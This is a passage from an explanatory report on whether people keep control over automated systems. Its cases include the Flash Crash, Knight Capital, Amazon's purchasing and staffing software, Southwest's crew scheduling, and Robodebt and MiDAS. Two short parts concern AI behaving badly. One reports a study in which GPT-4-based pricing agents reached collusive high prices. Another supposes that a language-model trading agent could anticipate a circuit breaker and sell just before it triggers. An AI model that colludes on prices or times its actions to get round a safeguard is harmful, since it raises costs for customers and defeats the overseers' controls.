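| 2:32 | The program starts selling. The first buyers include high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls by about 3 per cent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 but end up with only about 200 more than they had before. The price falls by another 1.7 per cent. |
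| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are below 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the crash. |

Tying sales to volume makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders then start passing the same contracts to one another, and volume rises to 80,000. The program now sells 7,200 contracts in a minute, although nobody new wants to own one. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar increase, with trading per minute during the crash nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

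The program's own sales could also make it speed up. If buyers resell each contract *k* times within a minute, one sale by the program adds *k* + 1 trades to that minute's volume. The rule then requires 0.09 × (*k* + 1) extra sales in the next minute. With no reselling, that is 0.09 of a sale, and the effect soon dies out. But once *k* is more than about ten, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling grows by itself. Real traders don't resell so regularly, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe the same kind of feedback. *The Flash Crash, Two Years On* (Biesenbach and Cipriani, 2012) explains that fast traders raised the volume by trading with one another, and the program responded by selling faster.

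The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold most of the rest in about six minutes afterwards, at more than twice that rate, while prices were rising. Fast selling was therefore harmful only when there were too few buyers, which the program could not take into account. The same company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using a mixture of human traders and programs that considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

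### Nothing had malfunctioned

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could test this because they had the exchange's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account had made it. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and labelled 16 of them High Frequency Traders. These 16 accounts bought and sold constantly, kept few contracts overnight, and took part in about a third of all trading before the day of the crash.

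The researchers then compared changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second, and found that the relationship did not differ significantly during the crash. As on the previous days, the sixteen accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The 2014 version of the study concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower investors. On the three days before the crash, they made 34 per cent of all sales to buyers with standing offers, but 55 per cent of those made just before a price drop. They behaved similarly on 6 May.

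The finding that these traders behaved as usual is well supported, because the data cover the whole E-mini market. The evidence about what started the crash is weaker. The regulators' account of the selling program drew partly on an early version of the same study, so the two are not independent evidence. Other researchers have emphasised that traders withdrew because they feared dealing with better-informed sellers, or that share trading was spread over too many exchanges. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

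According to the regulators, the selling program followed its rule and the fast traders kept to their usual limits. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing systems before and after release, but testing either program alone might have revealed no problem, because the danger came from running the programs together in a market with few buyers.

### Why one pause helped and others did harm

The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to return. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then set a single opening price by auction, so being a fraction of a second faster no longer brought an advantage. The price had been falling by more than a tenth of a percentage point every second, and it steadied as soon as trading resumed, though it might have recovered without the pause.

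People lost control of the market for a few minutes, and a limit they had set in advance restored it without any employee of the exchange having to notice the crash or decide what to do. Stopping the system was an acceptable safeguard because a five-second pause in trading does very little harm, but it might be dangerous for a hospital to lose power for that long.

Trading in individual shares went much worse, even though many firms had safeguards too. At about 2:45 the falling prices triggered automatic pauses in the systems of many market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. The pauses were meant to give people time to think. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much money their firms had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. Some firms began trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, and they could keep up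 with only some of their usual shares. Many firms left the market altogether.

But customers' orders kept arriving, and for some shares there were hardly any genuine offers left. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because market makers had posted absurd prices they never expected anyone to accept. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

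Each of these firms controlled its own system, and its staff could see that something was wrong, overrule the program and switch it off. But when many firms switched off their systems at the same time, they left sellers without the buyers they needed. The Chicago pause avoided this problem because it applied to both buyers and sellers. Regulators and exchanges soon introduced a similar safeguard for individual shares, known as a circuit breaker. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on every American exchange.

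### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, a single firm, Knight Capital, lost control of its own software. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how that program failed.

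Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. When switched on, Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight's staff wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

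On 1 August, when the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started running Power Peg without a working counter. It had 212 customer orders to fill, but it kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

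The speed of trading explains the size of Knight's loss, but not why the losses went on for so long. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw unwanted shares piling up soon after 9:30, so they were much better informed than the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. But they couldn't tell where the shares were coming from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the program while it was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

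Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating. At the average rate that morning, the program would have passed this limit in about a second. But the screen that staff used to monitor risk didn't display the limit, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the program. If it had been, the program could have been stopped nearly 45 minutes earlier.

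Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost almost $7.5 million because one of its systems used test data in real trading. It fixed that system without asking whether others might send mistaken orders. After the 2012 failure, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first case under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks. The rule had by then been in force for about a year, and Knight's own reviews had concluded that the firm complied, which is a reason not to rely on firms alone to judge whether their limits work.

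### Harm without a crash

A circuit breaker needs a clear sign that something is wrong, such as a sudden fall in price. The algorithms that companies use to set prices automatically may do harm without producing one. If they learn not to undercut one another, customers pay more even though no one has agreed to fix prices.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they charged more than competing firms normally would. When the researchers made one program cut its price, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This learned response kept undercutting from being profitable for long.

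*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) also provides some evidence from a real market, petrol stations in Germany. The researchers had to infer which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both had apparently adopted the software. Language models may not need long training to reach high prices. In a simulated market, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 reached high prices quickly. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices were.

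The owners of such programs can inspect them, change the prices they set or switch them off, which customers cannot do, but owners have little reason to act while profits are good. A competition authority could step in, but it usually looks for an agreement between companies, and there may not be one. More time to react would not help much, because the people who can act are not the ones being harmed.

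### Trading agents in 2026

Central banks are studying what might happen if AI agents made trading decisions. In early 2026 a committee of the British parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, rejected this in a letter that the committee published in April. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she said the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect trading. Its tests would focus on herding, in which many agents sell at the same time and make a fall in prices worse.

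In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a joint experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare these models with programs that follow fixed rules, find out what makes agents act alike, and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

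Language models do not necessarily follow the crowd more than people do. In laboratory versions of classic investment experiments, they relied mostly on their own information, although researchers could get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit. But if many firms used the same model, their agents could also sell together without copying one another, because they might interpret the same news in the same way. Similarly, the pension funds of 1987 didn't have to imitate each other because their models produced similar trading instructions.

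In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", in trading or in shopping and payments. The earlier crashes support her second point. Nobody could have approved each of Knight's 1,500 trades a second, and the market makers who switched to manual trading in 2010 couldn't keep up.

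People can still decide beforehand what agents may do and when they must stop. Breeden suggested that markets might need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Someone would have to choose the trigger before knowing how the agents would behave, and experiments like Project Logos could help them choose it.

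Choosing a trigger that agents could not anticipate would be harder. On Monday 19 October 1987, part of the market's fall came after reports that the New York Stock Exchange might close, and some investors may have been rushing to sell before it did. The selling program of 2010 could not do this, because it responded only to trading volume. An agent based on a language model could read the exchange's rules, work out when trading was likely to stop, and sell just before it did.

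## Do managers keep the power to overrule? Evidence from retail and logistics

If retail buyers lose the power to overrule software, the need for quick decisions is unlikely to be the main reason. A buyer who orders toys for Christmas has weeks to think, whereas the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff searched for a fault. At Amazon, senior managers took the power to overrule software away from employees in stages because they believed the software usually made better decisions.

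### How Amazon's buyers lost the override

Amazon employed "vendor managers" to buy goods from suppliers. The vendor manager for Tide detergent decided how much to send to each warehouse and when, and negotiated the price. In 2012 Amazon's leaders began asking whether software could do this work. They called the project Yoda, then renamed it Hands off the Wheel in 2015. Two accounts describe it, largely from interviews with former employees: the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, and TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Together they show five steps, some of which overlapped.

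1. **Advice.** Software forecast how many units of each product to stock in each region. Vendor managers saw the forecasts in their usual tools and made the decisions themselves.
2. **Free override.** The software began making the decisions, but vendor managers could easily change them. If a brand was about to run a big advertising campaign, its vendor manager could order more than the software had.
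3. **Override with reasons.** As the software improved, Amazon discouraged such changes. Vendor managers had to justify them, and some changes needed a senior manager's approval.
4. **Targets.** Amazon's leaders set high targets for the share of decisions that employees left entirely to the software.
5. **No manager.** From about 2016, suppliers who wanted to offer a "lightning deal", a short promotion, entered it in an online portal. Software decided whether Amazon liked the deal and how many units to buy.

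Vendor managers lost much of their power at the third and fourth steps, while they could still change orders. A manager has to justify changing an order but not leaving the software alone. Former employees said the push to automate made people reluctant to intervene. A target makes this worse because every override counts as a failure, even a correct one. If the vendor manager who knew about the advertising campaign had changed the order, the order would have been better but the team would have been further from its target.

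### What the software did better

Retailers lose sales when they order too little and have to discount the surplus when they order too much. Ralf Herbrich, who led machine learning at Amazon, had his team test each new forecasting formula on the previous year's orders and compare the results with those of employees. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. After several years, the forecasts convinced even some of the people whose work they replaced. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, called the software "a better model".

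The former employees who praised the software gave no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much better it was. It could also handle far more products. In a second excerpt in TheWrap, Herbrich said that a vendor manager once managed a few hundred products and now managed 10,000 to 100,000. An Amazon spokesperson said Herbrich meant these numbers only as an example.

The software also made mistakes that a shop assistant would have noticed. At one point it kept misjudging demand for basic clothes such as white socks. Herbrich ordered a review, which found 58,000 colour categories in Amazon's data, many created by misspellings. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours. Employees could still correct the system, but someone had to know enough about socks to notice that the forecast was wrong, and fixing it meant repairing the data, which is a different skill from deciding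 how many socks to buy.

Amazon moved many vendor managers to other jobs instead of dismissing them. One former employee knew of product categories where the staff shrank from 12 people to three in two years, and said nearly everyone he had known in retail had become a product or program manager. These employees seem to have done fairly well. But the company kept fewer people who regularly bought goods without the software, so it was less able to fall back on human buyers. Herbrich's original test also became harder to repeat, because there were fewer recent human decisions to compare with the software's.

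### Warehouse managers who refused

By 2026 Amazon was testing software that moved workers around its warehouses, according to a June Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The tool, called Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing about every three minutes and picks workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. In internal documents, Amazon's planners projected savings of nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. It also said that managers stayed in charge and the tool just gave them information faster.

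In July Business Insider reported that some managers had been resisting the software. The technology site IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese, based on the same internal documents and messages. Managers ignored recommendations and found loopholes in the rules. Some warehouses altered time records to hide hours people had worked. Soon after Amazon first tested automatic enforcement, one manager asked for it to be switched off at once, promising to explain later, and a product manager suspended it within minutes.

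The managers objected that the software cut staff after a brief dip in the number of packages and took people away from urgent work. One manager complained that its staffing changes kept packages going round the warehouse. Another asked whether the software took into account that a tall, heavy man might catch up on a backlog faster than a small woman of 67.

The managers' judgement wasn't always better than the software's. Some wanted extra workers in their own areas to keep output up, even when another part of the warehouse needed them more. Software that covers the whole building can avoid this problem, but it may lack information that a manager gets by walking across the floor. Altered time records also make it harder for Amazon to see how its warehouses work, so people who quietly evade a system can weaken the control of those above them.

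Amazon's planners argued that they could not measure the software's accuracy unless managers followed its recommendations. They had a point, because if managers accept only the recommendations they agree with, Amazon learns little about the rest. But if Amazon enforces every recommendation, it can't find out when a manager would have done better. It could learn about both by enforcing recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results with shifts where managers could overrule the software.

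The planners wanted to go further. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," they wrote, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). They measured success partly by a fall in how often managers changed staffing by hand, which resembles the targets Amazon had set for vendor managers.

Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document. It added that the messages came from a channel used by only a few managers and did not reflect the current state of the technology. This reply is consistent with the documents if they describe what Amazon hoped to do later. The same ambition appears in Kamnani's author profile on Amazon's site, in *Amazon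 Supply Chain and Logistics*, which says a different system, used to plan labour at more than 100 sorting centres, is moving the organisation towards "fully autonomous, 'hands-off-the-wheel' planning".

Many warehouse workers never had their managers' power to override software. BloombergQuint reports that Amazon's algorithms assign their tasks, set their productivity targets and identify those who miss them, although Amazon says people can intervene in most processes. If the company enforces the staffing software, managers will lose their power to override it.

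### The outages of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, thousands of shoppers had trouble using Amazon's website for several hours. Reports to the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by the evening, according to Insurance Journal. Amazon blamed a software change and fixed the problem the same day. The Financial Times reported that this was one of four serious incidents on the retail site within a week.

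How much AI contributed to the outages is disputed. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes reports by the Financial Times and CNBC based on internal documents. An early draft for a meeting about the outages listed changes made with generative AI as one factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that item before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the shop.

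Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who used AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra checks covered every change to critical systems, whether or not AI was used. The outages are weak evidence that AI-written code is unreliable.

The incident that did involve AI shows that human checks can fail. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have rejected the advice, but may have been influenced by automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily. Amazon also said its systems had allowed the engineer's mistake to affect more than it should have. Limiting how much damage a single change can do would help even when an engineer trusts bad advice.

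Amazon quickly corrected the fault on 5 March, which fits the assumption that organisations stop harm once they know about it. But Amazon had unusually good reasons to hurry, because shoppers immediately noticed that they couldn't check out and it lost sales until it fixed the problem. A staffing program that wears out workers or sends packages round in circles may do harm for much longer before senior managers see a reason to act.

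### Southwest Airlines runs out of schedulers

In December 2022 a winter storm disrupted air travel across the United States. Other airlines recovered quickly, but Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The airline had enough pilots but couldn't match them with its aircraft.

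Southwest used one program to rearrange flights and another, SkySolver, to assign crews. The first program took little account of where crews were, so its plans often didn't fit the people available. When the storm proved worse than expected, Southwest cancelled many flights shortly before departure. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, explains in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* that these late cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver. The program couldn't assign crew members to new flights correctly because it hadn't yet recorded the last change to their schedules.

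Casey Murray, president of the airline's pilots' union, gave senators a day-by-day account in *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray* (2023). He said schedulers had to find out by phone where crews were, and pilots waited on hold for hours. By 26 December schedulers were matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Managers had not put extra schedulers on reserve before the storm.

Schedulers working by hand made little headway because crews needed new assignments faster than they could make them. Suppose schedulers can reassign 500 crews a day, but the disruption affects 800 a day. After four days, 1,200 crews are waiting, and some of the earlier assignments are already useless because the flights have changed again. The queue shrinks only if fewer than 500 crews a day need new assignments. Southwest reduced the number of crews it had to manage by cancelling more than half its flights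 until 29 December. The cancellations caused new problems at first, because crews lost flights they had been due to work on. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline operated 517 empty flights to bring crews and aircraft back together.

Southwest had people who could schedule crews without SkySolver, but far too few for the number of flights it operated. On an ordinary day this didn't matter. When SkySolver fell behind, the airline no longer knew where some of its crews were and couldn't run its normal schedule. Southwest hadn't planned to stop using the software, but the failure showed how much disruption that would cause.

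Murray blamed years of underinvestment. His union had warned the airline about its scheduling since 2014, and in October 2021 a smaller breakdown led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million. The union bargains with the company, so Murray had an interest in blaming its managers. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said bad weather had caused the disruption and pushed the technology beyond what it could handle. But other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, according to Murray, so neither the weather nor the program alone explains the disruption.

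The disruption cost Southwest about $800 million, FlightGlobal reports. The Department of Transportation made sure Southwest paid passengers more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements, and imposed a $140 million penalty for slow refunds, missing flight information and poor customer service. The penalty was 30 times larger than any earlier one for breaking consumer protection rules. Fortune (2023) reports that Southwest disputed many of the findings. The department also investigated whether the schedule had been unrealistic, but closed that investigation without reaching a conclusion. It therefore penalized Southwest for how it treated stranded passengers, but not for having too few people to cope when the software failed.

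Southwest has since invested more than $1 billion in its operations. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation waived the last $11 million of the penalty because the airline had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre. The department's *Consent Order* (2025) credits this spending with much better performance. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third among the ten largest American airlines for both punctuality and completing scheduled flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. Much of the money for the operations centre went on better optimisation software, which should make another collapse less likely but may also give schedulers less practice at working without it.

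### Can the company still switch it off?

Amazon's vendor managers lost much of their power to overrule the purchasing software, but the company did not lose control of it. Executives could have withdrawn the software, dropped the targets, or let managers override it freely again.

Amazon's power to overrule its software also became harder to use. If each vendor manager looked after 400 products, as in the early days Herbrich described, Amazon would need 50,000 managers for 20 million products. At 10,000 to 100,000 products each, it would need only 200 to 2,000. Herbrich's numbers are illustrative, but even if they are wrong by a factor of five, Amazon could not quickly find enough experienced buyers to replace the software.

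Restoring the override would be much cheaper, but it might not achieve much. A vendor manager who works 2,000 hours a year can spend five hours on each of 400 products, 12 minutes on each of 10,000, or little more than one minute on each of 100,000. With so little time per product, managers can correct only the most obvious mistakes, even if they are free to change any decision.

The staffing software was still easy to withdraw in 2026 because the managers who wanted it off knew how to run a warehouse without it, so Amazon could suspend enforcement within minutes. Switching it off will become harder if managers spend years following its recommendations and new managers never learn to allocate staff themselves. An organisation can keep its ability to work without the software by having people regularly do some of the work themselves, though it then loses some of the savings.

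Competition may discourage a company from paying people to make decisions by hand. In 2018 Walmart and Target were spending heavily to catch up with Amazon's automation. Amazon's retail staff also faced competition within the company, from its largely automated marketplace, where other businesses sell their own goods. One person on the marketplace team might achieve faster growth than a team of 15 in charge of a retail category. By 2015 the marketplace was selling more than the retail side, reportedly with twice the profit margin. Retail managers who wanted to keep making decisions by hand would have found it hard to justify the expense.

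But competition didn't force every decision in these cases. The staffing software's projected saving of $193 million a year, even if accurate, would equal about 0.1 per cent of the $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026. Amazon could easily afford to let warehouse managers keep their override. Southwest also had money to spare, having announced $430 million in dividends two weeks before its collapse. Its rivals competed for the same passengers and still recovered from the storm more quickly.

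These decisions therefore look more like choices by companies that could have afforded more human control than like an agent-agnostic process, in which any other managers would have had to do the same. Amazon's purchasing software is a harder case, because a retailer that went back to buying everything by hand would have to pay thousands of people its rivals did not need, and would probably have to raise prices or sell far fewer products.

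## Who corrects an automated bureaucracy? Evidence from welfare agencies

When Amazon's website failed, shoppers could buy elsewhere, so the company had a good reason to repair it within hours. People who live on benefits cannot take their claims to a rival agency, and an agency that wrongly demands money from them may gain financially. Claimants depend on outsiders such as courts, regulators and journalists to force a change. In several countries, these outsiders took years to stop quite simple automated systems.

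### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) explains why one error in a modern agency can affect so many people. It describes how computers changed two Dutch agencies, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

Officials in the old grants office had wide discretion to decide how rules applied to each person. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a grant after seeing the student arrive by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision, and after a new law in 1986 most only typed in information from forms. Later, students began to enter it themselves.

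| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human part in each case** | Full | Partial | None, unless the person objects |
| **Key staff** | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| **Discretion in individual cases** | Ample | Little | None |

Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in automation. Unlike an official, a computer cannot be influenced by seeing who has a car, and they cite research that found decisions followed the law more closely when officials used such systems. But the agencies also lost the ability to make sensible exceptions. For example, Dutch law used to let a prosecutor reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but a 1990 reform ended this.

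Discretion remained because designers had to turn the law into software. They decided what vague terms meant and which records to link, and they could get it wrong. An administrative court rejected the way they had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses. A designer's mistake affects everyone the system handles, not just one caseworker's clients. It is also easier to correct, since one repair fixes every future case, but somebody has to get the agency to make it.

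### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits said they earned with what their employers told the tax office. Staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. Under the Robodebt scheme, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week and left it to recipients to explain any difference. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

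If a recipient did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

Someone who earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 has a yearly income of $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. In this example, which uses invented rates, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The person claims only when out of work and correctly receives $600 each time. On the averaged figures, the person earned $1,000 in each of those fortnights and should have received only $150. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to $6,435, although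 the person reported everything truthfully and owes nothing.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need benefits for part of the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Recipients could in theory correct the figures, but the department made this hard. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in trials in 2015, so the designers could expect to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against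 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected because they count different groups. The Commission's figure of about 381,000 covers people who received refunds, which totalled $746 million. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts all 526,000 people against whom the department raised unfounded debts, of which there were 794,000. Many of these people had not paid before the government cancelled their debts. Refunds and cancelled debts together came to $1.751 billion.

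### The warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warn that averaging may conflict with the law. |
| February 2015 | The social services minister, Scott Morrison, approves further work on the plan. Officials have told him that it would need new legislation. |
| March 2015 | Officials write a new version for Cabinet. They leave out any mention of averaging and state that no legislation is needed. |
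| September 2016 | The department launches the full online system. |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists report many false debts and a young man's suicide. |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reports that the debts are accurate on the available information. |
| August 2018 | A law firm advises in draft that averaging is not permissible. The Department of Social Services never has the advice finalised. |
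| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion. |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court declares that an average cannot prove a debt. |
| 2020 | The government agrees to refund or cancel the debts and settles a class action. |

Several institutions could have ended the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal, and the Department of Social Services sent him new advice from one of its own lawyers that supported it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning and a false account of how they had since dealt with it. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report. For the next two years ministers cited that report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee, so his investigation helped the government more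 than no investigation would have.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual decisions, ruled against averaging about 210 times, by Carney's count. The department applied each ruling only to the case concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed, because an appeal would have meant a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that it had to apply to every case. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so most people with the same problem never heard of them.

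Only about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 of the 794,000, reached the tribunal. To get there, people had to understand a calculation that the debt notices did not explain, and then go through two internal reviews. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, was an early critic of the scheme and is hardly neutral, but he bases the tribunal figure on records that the Commission's staff compiled.

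Two people went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings, much as it had dealt with the tribunal. But the case also led it to ask the Solicitor-General for advice. After receiving that advice, the government settled the second case, Amato, and accepted a declaration that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Unlike the tribunal's rulings, the declaration was public and concerned the method.

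The Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and criticised the Ombudsman's office, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies for failing to hinder the scheme. The designers intended almost everything the software did, so Narayanan and Kapoor would be right to call Robodebt an institutional choice.

### MiDAS accuses the unemployed

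Michigan went further than Australia by automating fraud accusations. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors had found that it was failing to collect fraud penalties. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* describes how the agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

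From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS decided without human review whether claimants had committed fraud. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that state law at the time required anyone found to have committed fraud to repay the benefits plus a penalty of 400 per cent. Someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

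Claimants had 30 days to appeal. But MiDAS reopened claims from as far back as 2007, and the agency sent many notices to old addresses. If claimants missed the deadline, the agency treated the finding as final even if they had never received the notice. Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the accused, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting money from some of them.

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93 per cent. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The state had re-examined only some of them at that point, and found that 93 per cent of those were wrong. Many later accounts apply the rate to all of MiDAS's findings, which would mean almost 50,000 false accusations. Kohl does this too, but also says that 40,000 people were wrongly accused, out of more than 60,000 findings. That would be an error rate of about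 two thirds, which still means that most of the accusations were false.

The agency kept penalties and interest in a special fund, which held about $3 million before MiDAS. Kohl reports that a year after the system started, the fund held more than $69 million. By 2016 it held about $155 million, and state legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Not all of this money came from false accusations, but neither the agency nor the legislature had a financial reason to look for them.

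The agency had also laid off many of the staff who used to do this work. In August 2015 it switched off automatic fraud findings and returned the decisions to trained investigators, so it had kept or rebuilt enough capacity to make them without the automated system. The company that built the system said officials acted only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue, telling the company, "I guess maybe you should turn it off now." The company had an interest in blaming its client, but Carr also describes years of public criticism before the agency intervened.

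The courts took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement seven years later. A judge approved it in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people qualified, partly because the state's Supreme Court had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015. They would receive less than $7,000 each on average, before legal costs. The state had already repaid some of the others. It also cut the maximum penalty to 100 per cent.

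### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people made the final decisions, and the outcome was just as bad. Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of tens of thousands.

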